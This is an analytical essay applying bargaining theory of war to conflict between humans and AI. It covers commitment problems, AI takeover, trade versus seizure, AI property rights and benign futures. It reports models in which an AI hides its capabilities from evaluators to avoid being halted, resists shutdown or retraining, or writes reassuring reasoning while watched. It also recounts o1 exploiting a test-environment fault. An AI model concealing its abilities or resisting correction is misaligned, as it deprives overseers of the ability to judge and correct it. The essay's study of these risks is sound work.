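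That leaves essentially two explanations for war between rational opponents. They may disagree about who is likely to win, because each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a settlement fails because one side could gain by breaking it later and has no way to bind itself to keep it.

### Who would fight, and over what

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this model to humans and AI. He considers AI that can do a wide range of human work and anticipate others' decisions, has goals that conflict with ours, and is roughly as powerful as we are.

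He expects goals to conflict because developers shape an AI's goals only indirectly. They reward certain behaviour in training, and the AI learns goals that happen to produce that behaviour. The reward may be a poor match for what the developers wanted, or the AI may learn a goal that produces the right behaviour in training but not in new situations. Almost any goal is also easier to achieve with more power, autonomy and resources, which researchers call instrumental convergence. An AI could therefore compete with people for energy or computers whatever its ultimate goal.

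Training already goes wrong, according to Goldstein, who cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that started to post racist and sexist tweets in 2016, and lists from Google DeepMind of almost 100 documented failures. These cases show that developers often get behaviour they didn't intend, but they are much weaker evidence that an AI would have stable, long-term goals it would fight a war for.

An AI with such goals would also need some way to fight. Goldstein counts any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict in pursuit of a goal as a war, so AI systems would not need a state of their own to wage one. He imagines them starting with labour strikes against the companies that employ them, then pooling money for research, voting online and funding police forces to protect AI systems from rogue humans and rogue AI. If those forces grew strong enough to resist a small country, the systems could then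 levy taxes. A very large AI corporation might also rival a state. Or AI systems could rebel within a country that had enslaved them, perhaps as guerrillas fighting a government too weak to stop them.

Each step in this story requires people to allow the previous one to succeed. A company whose AI went on strike would presumably retrain it or buy another, so AI systems would have to be hard to replace or shut down long before they had anything like a government. But the argument doesn't depend on these details, and would also apply to one powerful agent or to many copies of it acting together.

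### Disagreeing about who would win

Suppose the AI in the example has a 0.7 chance of winning, and knows this, while humans still believe the figure is 0.4. The AI expects 60 from a war and won't settle for less, but humans will concede at most 55, so no split satisfies both. Many splits would if they agreed about the odds.

| Beliefs about the AI's chance of winning | Least the AI will accept | Most humans will concede | Room for a deal? |
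|---|---|---|---|
| Both believe 0.4 | 30 | 55 | Yes |
| Both believe 0.7 | 60 | 85 | Yes |
| AI believes 0.7, humans believe 0.4 | 60 | 55 | No |

If humans go to war because of their mistaken estimate, their actual expected payoff is only 30 − 15 = 15, when they could have kept 40 by conceding 60. With these costs, the bargaining range disappears whenever the AI's estimate of its own chances is more than 0.25 higher than the humans' estimate of those chances.

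The AI can't solve this by announcing how strong it is, because an AI with a 0.4 chance of winning would gain from making the same announcement. It could try to prove its strength by revealing how it would win, but if its plan relied on a flaw in power grid software, humans would then fix the flaw. States face the same dilemma. Fearon quotes a historian who found that many Russians looked down on Japan's military before the Russo-Japanese War, possibly because the Japanese army had concealed its strength.

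Goldstein argues that such failures are especially likely with AI. Developers measure AI systems with benchmarks such as multiple-choice tests, and there is no obvious way to convert a test score into a chance of winning a war. Humans have never fought an AI, so neither side could learn from earlier battles. Much of the fighting might take place on computer networks, and biological and chemical weapons might have no effect on the AI side. People also understand little about how AI systems reach their decisions, and the systems can behave unexpectedly in situations unlike their training.

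These reasons could make both sides uncertain without making them disagree. If humans and AI were equally unsure, they might both put their chance of victory at 0.5 and divide the resources accordingly. Goldstein recognises this and suggests that their estimates might diverge because they analyse the same evidence differently or because either side bluffs. Many people may also refuse to believe that AI could be more than an obedient tool, which amounts to putting their own chance of victory at 1.

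Overconfidence seems the most plausible of these causes, but it doesn't fit easily into a model of rational opponents. Under Fearon's strict definition of rationality, two sides with the same information would reach the same estimate of each side's chances of winning, so their estimates could differ only if one had private information. Analysing the same evidence differently would not count as a rational reason to disagree. This is more of a problem for the model than for the prediction that overconfidence could lead to war, since real people are often overconfident.

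An AI might also gain by appearing weaker than it is. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) considers humans who would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If highly capable AIs are not too common, and what they give up to hide their ability is worth less than they can expect to gain, all of them hide it. Suppose that continuing to operate is worth 50 to an AI, and that evaluators catch 60 percent of attempts to hide. The expected gain from hiding is then 0.4 × 50 = 20, so the AI hides if what it gives up to do so is worth less than 20.

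In this model, an AI that shared human values would also hide its strength if it valued continuing to operate, so concealment would not be evidence of hostility. The result also suggests that if people were quick to halt any AI that seemed strong, they would tend to underestimate the AI they faced, which is the mistake in the last row of the table.

### Settlements that would not last

War is also possible when both sides know the odds exactly. Suppose that humans and an AI divide resources worth 100 in each of two periods, and that the winner of a war in the first period takes all the resources in both. War again reduces the humans' payoff by 15 and the AI's by 10. The AI has a 0.2 chance of winning in the first period, but as it improves, its chance will rise to 0.9 by the second.

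If humans fight now, they can expect 0.8 × 200 − 15 = 145. If they keep the peace, they can get at most the full 100 in the first period. In the second, the AI could expect 90 − 10 = 80 from a war, so it will leave humans at most 20. Peace is therefore worth at most 120 to humans, and they do better by attacking.

The AI would like to prevent this, because a war now is worth only 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30 to it. It could offer humans everything in the first period and half of the resources in the second, which would give humans 150 and the AI 50. Both would be better off than if they fought. But humans know that the AI will be able to break the agreement once it is stronger and insist on at least 80, so they have no reason to accept the offer unless something can hold the AI to it.

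Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects to be attacked. Whether it attacks therefore depends on the size of the shift. If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 0.6, it could expect 50 from a later war, humans could keep up to 50, and peace would be worth as much as 150 to them. In this example, humans expect more from fighting now than from any peaceful offer only if the AI's chance rises above 0.65.

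Goldstein expects a large and rapid shift in power. AI systems improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, and they sometimes acquire new abilities suddenly. AI may also do more and more of the research that improves AI, which could lead to an intelligence explosion. Sudden shifts are more dangerous than gradual ones, because rivals can often adjust to a gradual shift by bargaining as it happens. He cites Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as a historical example of preventive attack. However, the research he cites on data and computing power measures language models' accuracy and benchmark performance, not how quickly an AI would gain military strength.

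Some settlements would shift the balance of power. An AI would enter the next negotiation stronger if humans had let it improve itself, even a little, and weaker if it had accepted an off switch. Goldstein compares disputes over such settlements to the one over the Golan Heights in 1967, where control of the high ground would have given either side a decisive advantage.

Unlike states facing a rising rival, humans build the AI whose rise they fear, so they may be able to stop it without a war. In Mohseni's version of the two-period problem, humans can halt the transition to more capable AI, and they do so if they expect less from the later bargain than they have now. Halting may waste gains that both sides could have shared. A binding promise from the AI would avoid this waste, and Mohseni argues that such a promise is most likely to work if the two sides arrange it while humans still have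 leverage. Halting would no longer be an alternative to war if competing developers refused to stop, or if AI systems could prevent people from shutting them down.

The AI could also agree to stay weaker. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes gain by giving up part of its new strength, because its rival then has less reason to attack. An AI might accept a limit on its computing power for the same reason, as long as humans could check that it complied.

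Countries could face a similar problem with one another. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States might reassure its adversaries if powerful AI gave it an overwhelming advantage. Even substantial commitments might not outweigh the gains from exploiting that advantage, and adversaries who accepted that American intentions were good might still doubt that they would last. Humans would have at least as much reason to doubt that an AI's good intentions would last, since further training could change its goals.

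Another commitment problem arises when striking first gives a large advantage. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose an AI would win with probability 0.6 if it attacked first and 0.3 if humans did, with the same costs as before. The AI would need at least 50 to be better off waiting, but humans would concede at most 45, so no division would keep both sides from attacking.

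Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages alone often cause wars between states, though they can make other problems worse. First-strike advantages might be larger between humans and AI. Humans might be able to win at once by cutting power to the AI's computers, and the AI might be able to act before anyone had time to do so.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) presents a game in which humans either trust an AGI or try to pre-empt it, and the AGI either cooperates or fights. If the AGI has no incentive of its own to seize control, peace is stable, but so is a conflict in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. If the AGI has such an incentive, only conflict is stable.

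### Keeping a war limited

Enemies at war usually still share some interests, such as sparing each other's cities. Goldstein illustrates this with a simple game. If both sides limit the war, each gets a payoff of 0.4, and if both fight without limits, each gets 0.1. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

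The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies can settle on limits to a war without negotiating if some boundary stands out to both of them. He called such boundaries focal points, and examples include a coastline or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. Focal points often work best when they apply to both sides, so that each can answer a violation in kind. Goldstein argues that many would be missing in a war with AI. AI systems might have no civilians, cities or territory, so humans would have nothing comparable to spare in return for the safety of their own. The AI systems' data centres might also be inside human cities, where humans could not attack them without killing many people.

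This explains why a war might become total better than why one would start, although Goldstein counts missing focal points among the causes of war. He may also overstate the difference between the two sides. Data centres need chips, cooling and electricity, which are physical and expensive, and the two sides could plausibly come to an understanding not to attack each other's power supply. Goldstein himself revives a Cold War proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard, who wanted rivals to publish "price lists" for attacks. Such a list could match each human city with a cluster of computers.

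### How far the argument goes

Goldstein concludes that there is "a significant chance that AI and humanity will go to war", but does not estimate the probability. He thinks information failures and commitment problems are especially likely between humans and AI. He also argues that peace among humans depends on a fragile set of institutions and shared expectations, which may not extend to AI.

Another cause he mentions is that, if AI took many people's jobs, political leaders might start a war against AI as a distraction. Some scholars think Argentina's government fought the Falklands War in 1982 partly to divert attention from its problems at home. Mass unemployment could therefore make war more likely even if the AI systems would not have started one.

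His proposed remedies include better measurement of AI abilities, limits on how fast those abilities grow, and AI systems that reason more like humans. He suggests giving AI a territory, perhaps Antarctica, to supply the missing focal points. He also favours trade, legal rights for AI and democratic institutions in which AI could take part. Some of these proposals have conflicting effects. AI systems with their own territory and government would be easier to make a treaty with, but also better organised for war. He also suggests keeping AI systems so different from one another that they struggle to coordinate, but this would make them harder to negotiate with.

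His argument covers only the period in which humans and AI are fairly evenly matched, since an overwhelmingly superior AI would have little need to bargain. He thinks this period spans a wide range of AI abilities. Rapid progress would make war more tempting during the period, but would also shorten it, because AI would move through that range faster.

### Would all the AI be on one side?

AI might consist of millions of systems built by rival companies for different owners. They might have no more reason to unite against humans than humans have to unite against them, and a war could easily have people and AI on both sides. Goldstein replies that his argument only requires enough AI systems to cooperate that they could challenge a state. This is fair, but such a group might have to fight other AI systems as well as humans, so its chances of winning could be much lower than a model of humans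 against AI implies.

Divisions among AI systems would not necessarily make peace easier, because a treaty with one group would not bind the others or their successors. Mohseni models AI as a population of variants in which those that keep more resources for themselves spread faster. If aligned variants leave humans a share of their resources, variants that leave nothing will displace them unless the expected penalty at least equals that share. For example, if aligned variants leave humans 20 percent and monitors catch half of the variants that leave nothing, the monitors have to confiscate at least 40 percent of an offender's resources. If the monitors come from the same AI population, enforcement weakens as misaligned variants spread, and beyond a tipping point those variants take over.

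### Could AI make more credible promises than humans?

Engineers can copy an AI system and test it in thousands of situations, and some systems write out their reasoning in words that people can read. Governments can't check each other's intentions in these ways. Clifton suggests that AI systems could let their counterparts inspect copies of them, or build a successor whose goal was to carry out a treaty. In the two-period example, the AI might then be able to prove that it would leave humans 50 later, in which case there would be no need for war.

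Transparency could also help with private information, though an AI that reveals its military secrets makes itself vulnerable. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* studies agents that disclose such information only on certain conditions. For example, an AI might reveal its true strength only to an opponent that had already committed not to exploit the information.

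Clifton doubts that these methods would always be available, even between AI systems. AI might become able to start a destructive conflict before it could prove anything about its intentions. Designing more transparent successors might take so long that an AI would fall behind its rivals, and some very complex systems might be impossible to verify. Humans would also have to confirm that the copy they had inspected was the same as the system in use, and rule out that the AI behaved well, or wrote reassuring reasoning, because it knew that people were checking. These difficulties seem likely to grow as AI becomes more capable and verification becomes more important.

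Humans would also have to make credible promises, but nobody can copy and inspect a government to check whether it will keep them. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* discusses paying early misaligned AI systems to help make later ones safe, and treats credible commitment as a fundamental challenge. The payment would be a donation to a foundation that furthered the AI's interests, and developers would train the AI on documents about the deal.

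A deal would be easier to reach if the AI disliked risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AI to prefer, for instance, $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. An AI that valued resources by their square root would accept 16 for certain instead of a 0.4 chance of 100, even if fighting used up none of its resources. This would widen the bargaining range considerably. However, developers would have to instil this risk aversion in an AI whose other goals had turned out wrong.

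There is also some historical evidence that commitment problems can be overcome. Fearon acknowledges in *Fighting rather than bargaining* that long conflicts often end in negotiated settlements, which is a difficulty for the theory that they last so long because the sides can't trust each other. But the Allies demanded unconditional surrender from 1943, largely because they did not believe a deal with Hitler would be enforceable.

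### Bargaining between AI systems

If AI systems did become very good at binding themselves, this could cause new conflicts. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a plan for work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, Anthony DiGiovanni imagines two AIs disputing a resource. Each can create a successor that will always demand 60 percent, and each may hope to commit first so that the other has to settle for 40. But if verification takes time, both may lock in 60 before they find out what the other has done. They then end up in a conflict that both wanted to avoid, even though neither misjudged the other's strength or broke its word.

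More flexible commitments would help in some cases. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni) describes an AI that can commit to a rule that depends on its opponent's rule. For example, it might demand everything if it can prove that the opponent would give in, and otherwise accept no less than 50 percent. This still fails against an opponent that insists on 70 percent. An AI might also refuse to find out what its opponent has committed to, so that the opponent gains nothing by committing early, but the opponent could do the same.

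DiGiovanni therefore looks for ways to make failed bargaining less destructive. Two AIs could agree to bargain as they otherwise would and, if they failed to reach a deal, to simulate a war and abide by the result. With the numbers from the first example, a simulated war would give the AI 40 on average and humans 60, while a real war would leave them with 30 and 45. Another method is to give an AI a surrogate goal, something harmless that it cares about slightly more than its real goal, so that an opponent who wants to threaten it will target the surrogate instead.

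Neither method requires the two sides to agree on what would be fair. But if conflict became less destructive, each side might demand more, and an opponent that expected this might refuse to use these methods. AI systems or their developers could also accidentally rule the methods out by making hasty early commitments. Obedient AI would not remove the danger, because two governments could each instruct their AI systems to lock in demands the other would never accept.

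## Would a far stronger AI fight, trade or simply take control?

If AI can do every job better than people, including soldiering and weapons research, humans may have no realistic chance of resisting it. Goldstein's argument about war applies only while the two sides are fairly evenly matched. One reader, who had always pictured an AI disaster as something like a hurricane or an incoming asteroid, objected that nobody can negotiate with those.

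The bargaining model gives a similar result when one side is much stronger. Suppose humans and an AI are again competing for resources worth 100, but the AI is certain to win and would lose only 0.1 from the fighting. War is then worth 99.9 to the AI, so humans can keep at most 0.1. A peaceful settlement is still possible, but only if humans hand over almost everything. A takeover would not be a war if humans gave in, if the AI struck too fast for anyone to fight back, or if it took over the computers that armies rely on before anyone noticed.

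In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to give complete control of the world. He argued that the first superintelligent AI might gain such an advantage if it improved too quickly for rival projects to catch up. An AI might use this power kindly, but one that did not care about people would not spare them out of kindness. Humans could then keep only what was not worth the effort of taking, which would depend on how much the AI would gain and what could make taking it harder.

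### What the AI would gain

Humans occupy land and use energy and materials that an AI could use for its own goals. They could also build a second superhuman AI with different goals, which would be a far more dangerous rival than they are. An AI could act against humans for either reason without feeling any hostility.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky disputes the common reply that a superintelligence could leave the Earth alone because the solar system is big. The Earth receives about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French businessman, is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give any particular stranger $77, but this is no reason to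 expect that he will. Yudkowsky argues that an AI's ability to spare the Earth's sunlight is likewise no reason to expect that it will.

Yudkowsky stresses that he uses the comparison only to show that a powerful agent won't give up even a tiny part of its wealth for a goal it has no interest in. If it did care about people, it would not need a large solar system to support them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

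The argument also assumes that at least one AI would want nearly all the energy it could get. Yudkowsky expects this because companies train AI to solve hard problems, and such training rewards persistence. His example is a security test of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but a fault had stopped the program from starting. o1 scanned the network, found an error in the test system's set-up, and used it to start a new copy that printed the text. Yudkowsky adds that if a company built an AI content to sit in the woods with one solar panel, it would call the AI a failure and build another.

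The o1 test is evidence of persistence at an assigned task, which is different from wanting unlimited resources. An AI could work tenaciously on every task people gave it and stop when it had finished. But a single AI that did want unlimited resources would be enough for Yudkowsky's argument, if it was strong enough to act on its goals and nothing else stopped it.

The $77 comparison also gives the other side an argument, because if the Earth's sunlight were worth so little to an AI, even a small drawback to taking it would be a reason not to. This would be less reassuring before the AI had built anything in space, when the Earth would contain nearly all the resources within its reach. Yudkowsky's conclusion is the title of his later book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

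### Why gains from trade are not enough

Humans might hope to trade for their sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to planning to get $77 from Arnault by selling him a biscuit. Even if Arnault valued the biscuit at more than $77, he would not pay that much if he could buy one for less elsewhere.

The theorem of comparative advantage shows only that trading is better than not trading. It assumes that both sides will survive and keep what they have, so it does not compare trade with seizure.

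Suppose a village occupies land on which an AI could produce goods worth 100 a year. The villagers can do work that saves the AI 10 a year, and it would have to pay them 4 for that work.

| What the AI does | Its gain per year |
|---|---|
| Leaves the village alone | 0 |
| Trades with the village | 6 |
| Takes the land | 100, minus the yearly cost of taking and holding it |

Trade is better for the AI than leaving the village alone, as the theorem predicts. But taking the land is better still unless it costs more than 94 a year. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Europeans who reached the Americas. They could have traded peacefully with the people who lived there, but the land was often worth more to them than the trade.

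### What could make it hold back

*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* predicts a much less violent outcome, in which AI systems with goals of their own campaign for legal rights, take jobs and trade, because existing institutions would let them get much of what they want. In reply to the Arnault comparison, Barnett pointed out that workers regularly earn more than $77 from billionaires, and that some countries with almost no army are not invaded. The usual explanation is that taking things by force costs more than paying for them. A takeover plot could fail, and each additional ally would make it more likely to leak.

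In Barnett's scenario, AI systems would eventually produce everything while humans lived off their property and payments from the state. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, questioned how long this could last. The AI systems would all have more to consume or invest if they jointly stopped paying humans, so humans would be safe only as long as the systems failed to coordinate. Dai thought it was a bad bet to assume that superintelligences would find coordination difficult.

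Barnett answered that there might be no obvious line between humans and everyone else. More intelligent AI costs more to run, so he expects the economy to contain many AI systems of different abilities, some of them no smarter than people. A coalition against the unproductive might also turn on other property owners. An AI that helped to expropriate humans would therefore risk setting a precedent that could be used against it. Barnett expects AI systems to enforce the rules on one another, under laws descended from today's, and does not expect humans to police superintelligent AI.

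Dai replied that AI systems might learn to build less capable systems that shared their goals, in which case large groups would act as a single agent. Dai also argued that once technology stopped advancing, AI systems could foresee the remaining changes to their society and work out whether expropriating humans would ever cause them trouble.

Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* also makes the argument from precedent. Assadi asks why the rest of the United States does not expropriate Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution to remove Alaskans' rights and would easily win a civil war, so neither law nor military strength fully explains why Alaskans keep their property. Assadi argues that expropriation makes everyone fear being next, and that people then stop working and investing. He wants to give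 AI systems property so that they come to depend on the same system as humans, as he explains in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026).

An AI might refuse to help expropriate humans even if doing so only slightly raised the risk that other AI systems would later turn on it. Suppose taking part would increase its wealth by 1 percent, but it would lose everything if the others turned on it. It should refuse if taking part raised the chance of this by more than about one percentage point. If humans had only the Earth's share of sunlight and the AI already had the rest, an added risk of about one in two billion would be enough reason to refuse. On this reasoning, humans would be in most danger early on, when they still owned much of the wealth.

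Historical evidence is mixed on whether seizing one group's property does wider economic damage. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the property of wealthy merchants. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with Portugal because they could not recover loans from people in prison, so the damage spread well beyond the victims. But settlers in the Americas took land from its inhabitants for centuries while their own property stayed reasonably secure, because everyone knew which group was losing its rights.

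AI systems could probably draw a similarly clear line around humans, who are biological and would no longer do useful work. Barnett's argument is therefore most persuasive for a world of many competing AI systems that still face an uncertain future. It is much weaker if the systems can coordinate well, or if a few of them control the rest. Legal ownership might not protect people much either. *On owning galaxies* argues that an AI could respect property law and still get people to sign everything away.

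### A game of attack and trade

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Goldstein propose changing the law so that AI systems have more to gain from trading with humans than from attacking them. They begin with a game in which each side chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to attack the other side or ignore it. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently. Human attacks include shutting the AI down or retraining it to have different goals.

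| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. Whatever humans do, the AI does better by attacking, and the same is true for humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own.

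The exact numbers are illustrative. They reflect the assumptions that a winner can use what the loser would have used, that attacking is better than defending, and that fighting destroys resources, most of all when both sides attack. Salib and Goldstein recognise that other assumptions would produce a different game.

They think current law pushes humans and AI towards this one. An AI is its developer's property. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent, the company has good reason to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The courts and police would back the company, so the AI has a reason to resist all of them. Threatening to punish the AI would do little to deter it, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

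A legal right not to be deleted would help only in some cases. Suppose humans can exploit an obedient AI for a total of 5,000 and divide that with it as they choose. They must leave the AI more than 1,000, or it will attack, and keep more than 3,000 themselves, or they would do better to ignore the AI. Giving the AI 1,500 and keeping 3,500 meets both conditions, but no split would if the total were 4,000 or less. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since they would lose whatever it gave the AI.

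The two sides also couldn't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. Courts could enforce smaller contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. Without enforcement, a buyer does best by taking the goods and giving nothing in return. In Salib and Goldstein's example, this gives the buyer a payoff of 5, while an honest exchange gives each side 3. If the seller can sue, the buyer gets only 2 from cheating, so both sides keep the bargain.

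The AI would also need property rights, or anyone could confiscate what it earned. It would need the right to sue people who damaged it, since otherwise they could threaten it instead of offering it a deal. Companies already have these rights. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI a right to copy itself freely, improve itself or keep its activities private, because each could make humans less safe.

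A gain of 3 is tiny compared with 5,000, but trade can be repeated, and a successful attack ends it. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001. Peace is then an equilibrium, and a much better one for both sides than war. But mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting rights early, while doing so still requires humans to give something up, which makes it a believable sign that they want peace. *Consider granting AIs freedom* suggests that AI systems with secure rights would also have less reason to hide goals their developers dislike.

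The model probably makes peace look easier than it would be, partly because it assumes that future trades count as much as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more trades were necessary, but if the discount is steep enough, no number of trades will do. If each trade has a 0.1 percent chance of being the last, the two sides can expect about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 to each side, while an attack is worth 5,000. For trade to be worth more than an attack with these payoffs, the chance has to be below 0.06 percent per trade, which might be realistic if AI systems and humans made millions of small trades.

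The second assumption is that an attacker's total payoff is 5,000 no matter when it attacks. An AI that had already earned 4,000 from trade would gain only 1,000 more by attacking. But a real AI could probably keep most of its earnings and finish with about 9,000. Past trade would then do nothing to restrain it, and might have paid for its weapons. Its decision would depend on how much it still expected to gain from trading with humans.

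### If human work is worth nothing

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail if humans had nothing left to offer. An AI might still trade for land or minerals, but only until it had bought what it wanted. After that, peace would depend on the value of human labour.

Like Smith, they rely on comparative advantage to argue that human labour could stay valuable long after AI is better at everything. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, it may prefer to save its computing for primes and pay people to maintain its servers, since people don't need advanced chips to live. But if it is short of energy, it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply, because people need energy too and the AI would use less of it by doing the maintenance itself.

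Even in the favourable case, this shows only that the AI would gain something from hiring people. It might gain more by taking what they have, as in the village example. The gains from trade could also become very small, since in Restrepo's model human brains eventually supply a negligible share of the economy's computing power. If an AI gained 0.003 from each trade instead of 3, it would need almost 1.7 million trades to match an attack worth 5,000.

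A later extension of the one-shot game changes the payoffs according to how much humans and AI depend on each other. With moderate dependence, AI manages things like supply chains, while humans still run power plants and data centres. With deep dependence, AI also relies on human workers to maintain and expand its hardware.

| Version of the game | AI's payoff if only it attacks | AI's payoff if both keep the peace |
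|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Moderate dependence | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| Deep dependence | 3,000 | 4,000 |

If the AI expects humans to keep the peace, it has a reason to do the same only when it depends deeply on them. Even then, mutual attack is an equilibrium. If human labour became obsolete, robots would do the maintenance, so the AI would depend on humans much less and would again do better by attacking. The extension also considers AI companies and individual states in place of humanity as a whole, but leaves games with three or more players for future work. Such games could matter a great deal, because a third player might punish an attacker, as Barnett expects other AI systems to do.

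Salib and Goldstein say their proposal is for AI of moderate power. If an AI could overpower humans without risk or significant losses, they write, granting or withholding rights would make no difference: "We are dead either way." But they consider the moderate range very wide. To exceed it, an AI would have to win with few losses and before humans could destroy what it wanted.

Humans might be able to protect themselves in a way that does not depend on their labour. Salib and Goldstein mention a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked. Losing those chips might harm the AI far more than humans. An off switch that worked only some of the time could also make an attack too risky. However, a far stronger AI would look for ways to disable such systems first, and people would have to trust the systems not to respond to a false alarm.

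Rights could even make the eventual outcome worse. A moderately powerful AI might trade peacefully, invest its earnings in becoming stronger, and attack once it no longer had anything to fear. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight or to buy weapons and political influence, with penalties far larger than the immediate harm. Humans would have to detect violations and impose the penalties, which would become harder as AI took over more of the work of government. Companies might also be unable to profit from building AI systems that had rights of their own, a commercial obstacle that AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) discusses.

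Assadi's version is better suited to a world in which human labour is obsolete, because it requires AI systems to value secure property among themselves but not to want anything from humans. However, it works only if each system has something to fear from the others. A single AI with a decisive strategic advantage would have nobody to fear, and would leave humans their land and sunlight only if it wanted them to have these things.

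## What would a benign outcome look like?

The end of paid work could turn out well in three ways, which differ in who has the final say. Humans could stay in control of AI that obeys them. There could be a benevolent takeover, in which an AI that nobody could stop takes control and uses it for the good of humans, who would still have land, sunlight and good lives. Or humans and AI systems could live under institutions that neither side controls alone.

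The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible aftermaths of superintelligence in *Life 3.0* (2017). Six of them help show what would count as benign.

| Tegmark's scenario | What happens | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian utopia | People abolish property, machines provide for everyone, and nobody builds a superintelligence | Humans |
| Enslaved god | People confine a superintelligence and use what it invents | The humans who hold the controls |
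| Libertarian utopia | Humans and superintelligences live side by side under property rights | Both in law, mostly AI in practice |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI openly runs society under strict rules, and most people approve | AI |
| Protector god | An AI steers events so discreetly that many people doubt it exists | AI |
| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some humans alive and safe, and they hate it | AI |

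If "benign" only meant that humans survive in comfort, the zookeeper scenario would qualify, since its humans have food and shelter, even though everyone in it regards it as a disaster. Requiring people to be happy would rule out the zoo but not the protector god scenario, where people are content partly because they are wrong about who runs the world. Someone who minds being deceived would reject that too. The enslaved god scenario could be benign for humans but terrible for the AI, if the AI has feelings. The egalitarian utopia probably satisfies the most people, though not those who value private property, and it lasts only as long as everybody refrains from building a superintelligence.

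### If humans stay in control

Human control is benign only if the AI follows instructions and the people who give them are willing to share. The AI would have to obey people even when it could easily overrule them, and stop when told to. But its obedience would not make its owners generous, and it would carry out a coup if a government ordered one, just as it would run a welfare programme.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho accepts that AI might create a superabundant world with unprecedented freedom. Carvalho is more concerned with an unlikely but very bad case, in which AGI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic and egalitarian institutions. Rule by a few humans would lie between war and a benign outcome, even if every AI did exactly what its owners asked.

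The main attraction of human control is that a society could give its machines new objectives if it later decided the original ones were wrong.

### If humans and AI share institutions

Shared institutions would last only under the conditions that Barnett and Assadi rely on: there are many AI systems, none is strong enough to ignore the others, and it is hard to take away the rights of humans alone.

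Even then, humans would own a shrinking part of the world. The economists Jakub Growiec, Klaus Prettner and Maciej Szkróbka describe a "dual" economy of this kind in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a survey of policies for sharing the gains from AI. They expect the human share to gradually vanish. Suppose humans own 90 percent of everything at the start and their wealth grows by 2 percent a year, while that of the AI systems grows by 20 percent. After 30 years, humans are 81 percent richer but own about 6 percent of the total.

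People could live very well on 6 percent. But the AI systems would by then have most of the means to rewrite the rules, and the two economies would still be competing for Earth's energy, land and minerals. Growiec and his co-authors think the AI might eventually take all the capital and then set the amount people received, "potentially at zero".

### If an AI rules well

A benevolent takeover needs an AI whose goals are right before it gains power, because nobody can correct it afterwards. Developers therefore couldn't rely on their usual method of releasing a product and seeing what goes wrong. Testing the AI while it was weak would reveal little about what it would do once it was in charge, because a weak AI has good reason to behave well whatever its goals are.

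Deciding what the right goals would be is also hard. If the designers gave the AI their own moral beliefs, they would probably make some of their mistakes permanent, as the most enlightened people of 1700 would have done. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should instead work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He called this coherent extrapolated volition.

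Yudkowsky's simplest example is a man who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. He asks for box A, but his extrapolated volition is for box B, because the diamond is in B and he would ask for that box if he knew. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out something like this for everyone at once, allowing for how people's values would develop if they learned more and spent longer growing up together. The AI would then act where these extrapolated wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. For example, it would end cancer if nearly everyone would want that, but leave religion alone if people would still be divided over it.

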